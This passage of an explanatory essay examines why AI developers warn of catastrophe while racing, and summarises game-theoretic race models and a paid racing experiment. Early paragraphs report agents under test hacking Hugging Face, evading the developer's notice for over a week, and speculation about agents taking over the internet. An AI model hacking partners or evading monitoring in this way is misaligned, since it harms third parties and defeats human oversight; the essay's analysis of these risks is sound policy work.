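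Other developers have had similar problems, including the break-ins that Anthropic announced the same summer. METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is guessing how quickly the agents' abilities will grow, but his scenario doesn't require their motives to be any worse than they were in July.

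### A resignation in September

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon does not think that today's systems are an immediate threat to civilisation, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. He had worked there for only four months,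 so his resignation is better evidence of what people inside these companies believe than of anything Anthropic had done.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Nobody can measure these probabilities. Hubinger works closely with the models, which should make him better informed, but people who fear AI may also be more likely to choose a job like his.

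### What the sceptics say

Some sceptics think that superintelligence is distant or will never arrive. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts expect AI never to develop the abilities that loss of control would require, and that shortages of data or energy could slow progress before 2030. They also describe AI's abilities as "jagged", since the same model can answer expert questions and miscount the objects in a picture. This unevenness is a good reason not to extrapolate from test scores to superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about harm. As Pachocki points out, an AI does not need to match every human ability to become dangerous, only enough of them. The agents in July, for example, needed to be good at hacking and persistence. The argument that superintelligence is distant has also weakened during 2026, as models have become able to complete longer tasks.

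Others think developers can manage the risks because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it does much harm. The July incident partly supports this view. Hugging Face expelled the agents, the damage was limited, and investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives by reading their chains of thought. OpenAI then tightened its monitoring and its test environments. But the developer with the most information failed to notice for more than a week, and its chief scientist expects this kind of monitoring to get harder. Their view depends on monitoring improving faster than the models do, and it's unclear whether it will.

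A different group doubts the people giving the warnings. Huamani reports that these sceptics see the talk of danger as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Someone can hold this view and still think the danger is real.

### Why warn and invest at the same time?

The simplest explanation is that the leaders expect enormous benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who expects this much good can rationally accept a serious risk, although the rest of the world has not agreed to share it. But the expected benefits are a much better explanation for building superintelligence at all than for building it quickly.

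Developers often explain the hurry by saying that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. Amodei argues that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", or else deprives people of its benefits. Pachocki similarly argues that defenders will need very capable, aligned AI to protect against dangerous AI from elsewhere. He calls this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

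This argument is hard to dismiss, because one company's withdrawal would leave the others racing. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and at most one of them can be the most careful. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build a more safety-minded company, which became another strong competitor. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Developers also have more freedom to slow down than the argument suggests. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early signs that the company's next model might reach its own "Critical" threshold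 for cybersecurity risk. A pause of a few weeks is a small sacrifice, but OpenAI made it without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

A more hopeful version is that a leading developer can set standards for the rest. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as on ability. There is some evidence that it works. In September he promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But admitting evaluators is much cheaper than delaying a product, so this is little evidence that rivals would copy a costly standard. A developer also has to stay near the front to set an example, and staying there requires the same spending as trying to win.

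Companies may also take risks because they keep most of the gains and others bear most of the losses. Suppose that releasing a model early earns a company $10 billion and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs the world $50 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $50 billion. But a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is at most $1.5 billion, and the release looks profitable. (The numbers are invented, except that $1.5 trillion is what investors paid for Anthropic.) The Delphi panel described a similar mismatch when it named AI developers and governing bodies as most responsible for addressing the risks, and users and the public as most vulnerable to them.

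Extinction fits this explanation less well, because the owners would die too, so they would have a strong selfish reason to avoid it. That reason is much weaker if they expect rivals to create the danger anyway, because a researcher who quits would then give up a fortune and be hardly any safer.

People within a company may also disagree. Safety researchers can write the warnings while other people sign the contracts for data centres, and shareholders can supply the money without believing the warnings. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, yet only one of them left. But disagreement cannot explain why leaders such as Amodei and Pachocki warn about speed and also help to direct work that increases it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that the field as a whole should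 greatly accelerate.

The warnings may also be advertising, since calling a model dangerously capable promotes its capability. Developers do mix warnings with promotion. Pachocki's essay includes the news that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor. Safety can also be a convenient reason for a commercial decision. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, but that autumn it also had trouble raising money at the valuation it wanted.

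But marketing does not explain the warnings well on its own. Few customers will be impressed that a company failed to notice its own agents hacking a business partner. Coxon gave up money to issue his warning by resigning two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. He also says that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). If the warnings were mainly advertising, the public versions should be stronger. I'd put limited weight on this claim, since it is one man's account of private conversations.

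### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of what company leaders have said so far fits several explanations at once. Their behaviour in particular situations would be more informative.

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone less careful would do it | A developer slows down once its rivals verifiably do | It uses their slowdown to pull ahead |
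| Leaders can set standards | Rivals copy measures that cost them sales or time | Rivals copy only the cheap measures |
| Private gains, shared losses | Developers take more care when they must pay for harm to others | Liability makes no difference to their speed |
| Disagreement inside firms | Internal records show safety staff losing arguments over releases | The people who fear the danger most also approve the releases |
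| Warnings promote the product | Warnings grow stronger before launches and share sales, and are milder in private | Private warnings are at least as strong, and companies publish them when it hurts sales |

Outsiders can already check some of this, such as whether the timing of warnings follows that of share sales. Internal records are harder to get, but lawsuits or evaluators working inside the companies could reveal them. A developer's response to a slowdown by its rivals would be especially informative, but nobody has been able to observe one because no leading developer has yet slowed down in a way the others could verify.

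## Why rivals who share a danger may still race: the formal models

Researchers have no verified slowdown to observe, so they have mostly used game theory to study how rivals would respond to one. They give each company a set of choices and payoffs, then look for an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. These models can show when companies would risk a disaster that would harm them all, though not how dangerous AI is.

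### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

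A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, the teams have similar capabilities and cutting precautions can easily decide the race.

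Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so every team chooses this level of safety.

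When all capabilities are public, the strongest team's lead over the second team, Δ, limits how much safety it can keep. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so if the leader's safety is higher than that, the second team does better by overtaking it.

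The table gives the results for all three situations, with k standing for en − e + 1. Safety can't go above 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en |
| Only their own | x/k, where x is the winner's capability | 1 − µn/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is above e |

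Setting µ to 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows nothing prepares for an average race, in which a small cut in safety rarely changes the winner. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. Teams that learn they are far ahead become safer, but not by enough to offset the added danger in close races. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge can be safer than private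 knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, such as Amazon, should have less enmity than a founder whose fortune is in one of them. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

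The teams themselves lose when safety falls. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and notes that, averaged over capabilities, each team is equally likely to win. Each team's expected payoff is therefore proportional to expected safety. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, that payoff falls from 0.50 with no information to 0.29 when all information is public.

### More companies, and racing at a loss

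In Armstrong's model, the only disadvantage of taking precautions is falling behind in the race. Real precautions also use researchers' time and compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

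They also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an invented example, ten firms can race for AGI, which has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $50 billion. If there is no disaster, the winner gains $40 billion, so the winner's expected value is minus $5 billion. But if one firm stays out while the other nine race, it still expects to lose $25 billion. Joining gives it a one-in-ten chance at the prize and reduces its expected loss to $23 billion. All ten firms therefore race, although they would all be better off if none did.

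Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Developers make a similar argument about less careful rivals, but a firm in this position only needs to believe that the danger will be about the same whether or not it joins, not that it is more careful than the others. In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that slows everyone protects them from a race they expect to lose money on.

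Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limits on compute could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry.

### Two firms that can change speed

In both of these models, firms decide once and can't respond to their rivals, whereas actual developers watch one another for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed whenever they like, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit.

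A safety threshold also rises over time, at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. It stands for the state of alignment research, or for how well institutions have prepared. While both firms are at or below the threshold, there is no danger. If either goes above it, both face a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

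Firm 1 earns profits at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10 a year. If two tied firms both race, their profits grow by 10% a year until disaster strikes. If both move along the threshold at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow by 5% a year without any danger. Racing therefore gains them five percentage points of growth a year, and costs them a yearly chance λ of losing everything. With a constant hazard, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

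λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

which here is 5% a year. The values behind this comparison, as multiples of current annual profit, are 1/(r − g(α − β)) for pacing and 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) for racing, where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits.

The 5% threshold compares two joint outcomes, both firms pacing forever and both racing forever. It doesn't determine which will happen, because no firm can choose its rival's speed. If a firm on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that always races, slowing to speed g until the rival catches up avoids the hazard for a while but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The rival races either way, so β doesn't affect the comparison. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only when λ is above (1 − g)α. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, that is 15% a year, three times the joint threshold.

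Fudenberg and Koh's main result has three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Either firm would gain by racing, whatever its rival did.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is.

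If the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, λ becomes an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive. The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it is widest where a rival's progress damages a firm's profits most. The next table applies the formulas to the example, with a discount rate of 15%.

| Hazard a year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibria | Longest joint pause worth making |
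|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Both | 0.9 years |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Both | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing | 5.2 years |

The last column concerns firms already above the threshold, which would have to pause until safety caught up. At a hazard of 8%, if the pause would last more than about 2.3 years, the lost growth and continuing danger outweigh its benefits, so the firms keep racing even in the pacing equilibrium. Firms that wait too long may therefore lose the chance to cooperate, which makes Pachocki's warning about speed more urgent.

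In the middle region, the firms can sustain a promise to pace without outside enforcement. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever after any breach. Forgiving a breach would weaken the threat. Without such an understanding, slowing down is less profitable than racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down alone gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately.

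The 5% threshold also depends on the invented growth rate. If tied firms' profits doubled every year, α − β would be 0.69 and the threshold would be about 35% a year. Firms would also have to discount the future at more than 69% a year for the sums to stay finite. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than that, more than doubling each year, so the gains from racing may be much larger than in the example, at least for a few years.

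### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Companies use models internally before they release them, so one can be ahead without its rivals knowing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race for time L before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

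With the example's numbers and a hazard of 5%, the firms are indifferent between the two joint outcomes, and any lag makes pacing fail. At 6%, pacing can hold only if the lag is no longer than about one year. At 8%, the limit is about three years. Above 15%, pacing can hold with any lag, because the danger alone deters a breach.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag. Their calculation probably understates how much hidden models matter, since it treats a model as harmless until its developer deploys it, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested.

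Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result, that information makes a race more dangerous, because their teams choose only once and can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach, and the threat of a response deters breaches when firms can see them quickly. Publishing capabilities without any way to respond could still make a race more dangerous.

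Quicker detection can also discourage firms from stopping. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't restart once they stop. When the danger is high, each firm wants both to stop but would rather stop second. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. Faster news gives each firm more reason to stop first, since its rival will soon see the stop and follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When the firms only partly trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and a larger improvement can restore it. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

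### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each player does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If this is right, the companies cannot rely on each other's promises to slow down unless someone enforces them.

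*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the game changes as the danger increases. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and a disaster is worth −9 to everyone. If both players race, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs depend on how likely the winner's AI is to cause a disaster:

| What a player does | Disaster 5% likely | Disaster 20% likely |
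|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does the rival | 0 | 0 |
| Races while the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Races, and so does the rival | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pauses while the rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% risk of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is better whatever the rival does. At 20%, a player still prefers to race if the rival races, but now prefers to pause if the rival pauses. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. An agreement then depends more on assuring each player that the other will pause than on punishing those who race. If winning is worth W and a disaster costs D, the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster passes W/(W + D), here 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race.

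Some company leaders describe their position in terms that fit a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements don't commit the speaker to anything, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make them.

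The essay assumes that AI is equally dangerous whether one side builds it alone or two sides race. That may not hold, because in Armstrong's model a team with a large lead can take more precautions. Suppose a disaster is 20% likely in a race but only 5% likely if one side builds AI alone. Racing while the rival pauses is then worth 0.5 again, so pausing together is no longer stable. But pausing while the rival races is worth −1.4, compared with −1.8 if both race. Each side would want to be the only one racing, as in the game of chicken.

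In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the middle region is also a stag hunt, but the low-risk region isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Below the joint threshold, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. A prisoner's dilemma arises when the firms' progress stays hidden from each other for too long. Both would then prefer joint pacing, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on how well companies can see one another's progress, which they can change.

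### How well the assumptions hold

**Two firms.** At least half a dozen companies train frontier models, and an agreement among them is probably harder to keep than one between two. If each of five rivals is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Some results still hold with more than two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that immediately see each other's decisions still stop before a fixed point, however many there are, but only if every firm also trusts that the others are rational.

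*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* treats safety progress as outside the firms' control, with the threshold rising at rate g whatever they do. In practice, developers do much of the safety research themselves, and slowing down could help or hinder it. Slowing down could free researchers and compute for safety. If that raised g from 0.5 to 0.8, the joint threshold in the example would fall from 5% to 2% a year. But some safety research needs advanced models to study, which was Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause letter. If slowing down lowered g to 0.3, the joint threshold would rise to 7% a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead lets safety knowledge build up through research.

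In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the hazard. Real company leaders disagree about it, at least in public. According to the LessWrong essay, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". In the example, a firm that believes the hazard is 4% a year values racing at 11.1 and pacing at 10, so it races. A rival that believes the hazard is 8% would prefer that both firms pace, but it would slow down alone only if it believed the hazard was above 15%, so it races too. One optimistic firm is enough to start the race, and adding companies makes it more likely that at least one will be optimistic.

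People also react to rivals in ways that have little to do with their estimates of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move.

The example assumes that a disaster ends all profits, but most accidents would do much less damage. Hacking by OpenAI's agents in July barely affected its competitors' earnings. If each disaster halved both firms' profits instead of ending them, the joint threshold in the example would double to 10% a year. Companies have a much weaker shared interest in preventing accidents they expect to survive.

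**The model counts the firms' lost profits but none of the harm to the public.** At a hazard of 3% a year, both firms in the example prefer racing, even if they could have a perfectly enforceable agreement to pace. Over ten years of racing, the chance of disaster would reach 26%. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade corresponds to a constant hazard of at least about 1% a year. At a 1% hazard, two profit-maximising firms in this example would race even if they both accepted his estimate.

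Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted some of society's losses. This would not help in the race to deploy AGI first that Tan models in *The Suicide Region*, where the shared cost of a catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision because each suffers it whoever wins. Caring about the rest of the world changes a company's decision only if the company believes that slowing down would make the catastrophe less likely.

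Liability can make firms take into account more of the harm they cause. *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it first. A firm with no rival releases at the best time for society if its share of the harm matches its share of the benefit. For example, if consumers gain four times as much as the firm does, the firm should pay a fifth of any damage. With two firms, even well-designed liability isn't enough. Each may rush its release to win customers or, if testing is unreliable, wait too long, hoping its rival will discover the dangers first.

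## How much competition speeds development: a calibrated estimate and an experiment

Formal models of racing rarely estimate how much of the speed of development comes from competition. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to calculate this in November 2026 for a race between three AI companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports what people did when they played a simple race for money.

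### How Gan's model works

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, each company spends 50% of its compute on capability research (making stronger models), 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Compute doubles every six months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that training compute has grown at roughly this rate since the early 2010s. Stronger models also do research faster, so progress accelerates. At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in about the last three months.

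A company has to quadruple its research compute to go twice as fast, because the pace depends on the square root of compute. That square root doubles every twelve months, so the research a company accumulates in T months is proportional to

√x × (2^(T/12) − 1),

where x is the share of compute it spends on research. At full speed T is 18 and the bracket equals 1.83. If the company halves x from 50% to 25%, √x falls by a factor of 1.41, and the bracket has to rise to 2.59 to make up for it. This happens after 22.1 months. With a fixed stock of compute, the same cut would have stretched the period to 25.5 months. Halving research therefore costs only about four months, partly because the slower company has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

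Keeping a model of a given ability in use carries some hazard every month, and each step up to a stronger model carries a hazard of its own. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both hazards by e^(−S). A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but it also prolongs the exposure to existing models. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

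Companies hurry because arriving early helps them win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of the period. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

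### How much speed the contest and the shared danger add

Suppose one company considers reaching superintelligence a month later. It loses 0.25% of its expected value because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning fall. It will accept the delay only if its own chance of survival improves by at least 2.75%.

Gan measures the value of a month by how much the cumulative hazard would fall if all three companies took a month longer. If only one company does, the hazard falls by a third as much. The delay also protects the two rivals, but the company doesn't count that benefit, which is called the *hazard externality*. A racing company therefore slows down only if a month is worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

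A common rule sets the same research share for every company. They all arrive later together, so nobody's odds change, and another month of delay pays off as long as it is worth at least 0.25%. The table shows what happens with each force alone. (The 37 months follows from the arrival formula, and the other figures are Gan's.)

| What drives the companies | A month must be worth | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
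|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule takes almost four times as long as the race and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, that closes 63 points of the gap, or 91%. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the benefit of delay responds three times as strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

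After 69 months of doubling, compute would be nearly 3,000 times larger, so even a research share of 0.06% would exceed all the compute the company had at the start. This growth is probably the least realistic part of the result. Investors pay for data centres largely because they expect better models, and they seem unlikely to fund a 3,000-fold expansion while models barely improve.

The common rule is also the one that is best for the companies, not necessarily for the public. The companies' payoffs leave out what customers pay them along the way, and Gan discounts future profits at only 3% a year. At 15% a year, a month of delay would have to be worth 1.25%. Going by the table, the common rule would then last between 37 and 55 months, with a chance of catastrophe between 12% and 33%. If the rule can delay AI by at most a year, for example because of foreign rivals, the chance of catastrophe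 is 47%.

### Safety quotas, more companies and open publication

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed helps much less. If every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%. Safety research has diminishing returns, so five times the compute produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The companies also respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and put the other 75% of their compute into capability research. Adding a common rule on research to the same safety share lowers the chance to 4.1%. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord of September 2026, which asks for safety controls but sets no speed limit.

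Putting 75% into research and 25% into safety leaves nothing for customers. No company with Anthropic's computing bills could afford that, so the model probably overestimates how much companies would offset a safety quota.

Adding companies speeds up the race. Two companies would each spend 11% of their compute on research and take almost 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would each spend 95% and take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. With each newcomer, a company has one more rival to take the prize from and takes a smaller share of the danger into account. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas each company in Gan's model brings its own compute.

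These figures are for a fixed total hazard divided among the companies. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, companies may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, up to five companies.

Open publication could slow the companies as much as a common rule does. If they all published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. A company that did more research would bring superintelligence and its dangers sooner for everyone, so it would have the same reason to slow down as the industry as a whole. In practice, publication would fall well short of this, because any delay in publishing would give a company a head start, companies would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use the rest.

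Restraint by one company achieves much less than the common rule. If one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of the one the common rule achieves. A promise by all three to stay at 0.06% wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. But the companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond to a breach as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

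### Where the inputs come from and when the calibration fails

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% of their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if competition were why companies race, and how slowly the same companies would go without it, but it can't show that competition is the reason.

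The baseline assumes that racing companies spend 55% of their compute on research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports a higher figure from one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. But changing the research share in the baseline doesn't change the contest's share of the gap if the 18 months and the 75% stay fixed.

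The effect of safety research matters far more, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured it. The baseline uses another number from the AI Futures Project's example, a 40% chance of catastrophe if the government capped each company's risk, and treats it as the result of a 12-month pause. It also assumes that half of the usual safety learning comes with time and needs no dedicated compute. Under these assumptions, safety knowledge would cut the hazard about fivefold over 18 months and nearly 400-fold over 69 months. If methods developed on weaker models fail on much stronger ones, a lot of the benefit of waiting disappears.

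When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, for an average of 44%. So when the danger is lower, the hazard externality becomes the larger part of the explanation.

If the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, the calibration fails, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push companies past a 50% research share, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. A chance that low is a realistic possibility. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5–10%, although these estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

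It also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because the same total danger then falls in fewer months and hurrying through them avoids more of it. With a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals use 50% of their compute for research does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can than by matching them, so 50% can't be an equilibrium. The median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model run from 9 to 18 months, so the result fails for part of the range that the group considers likely. Companies would still race in these cases, using 95% of their compute for research if Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the baseline.

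The fit also fails if we assume that existing models, rather than the development of stronger ones, cause more than about 79% of the danger, or that a 12-month pause would still leave more than about a 49% chance of catastrophe. It still works with a longer takeoff of 36 months, and the common rule then takes 84 months.

### A race between paid participants

For the experiment, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant acted as a company in a technological race against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an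 average of nine.

In each round, both players earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

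If both players always chose Safe, each could expect 59 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 points in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

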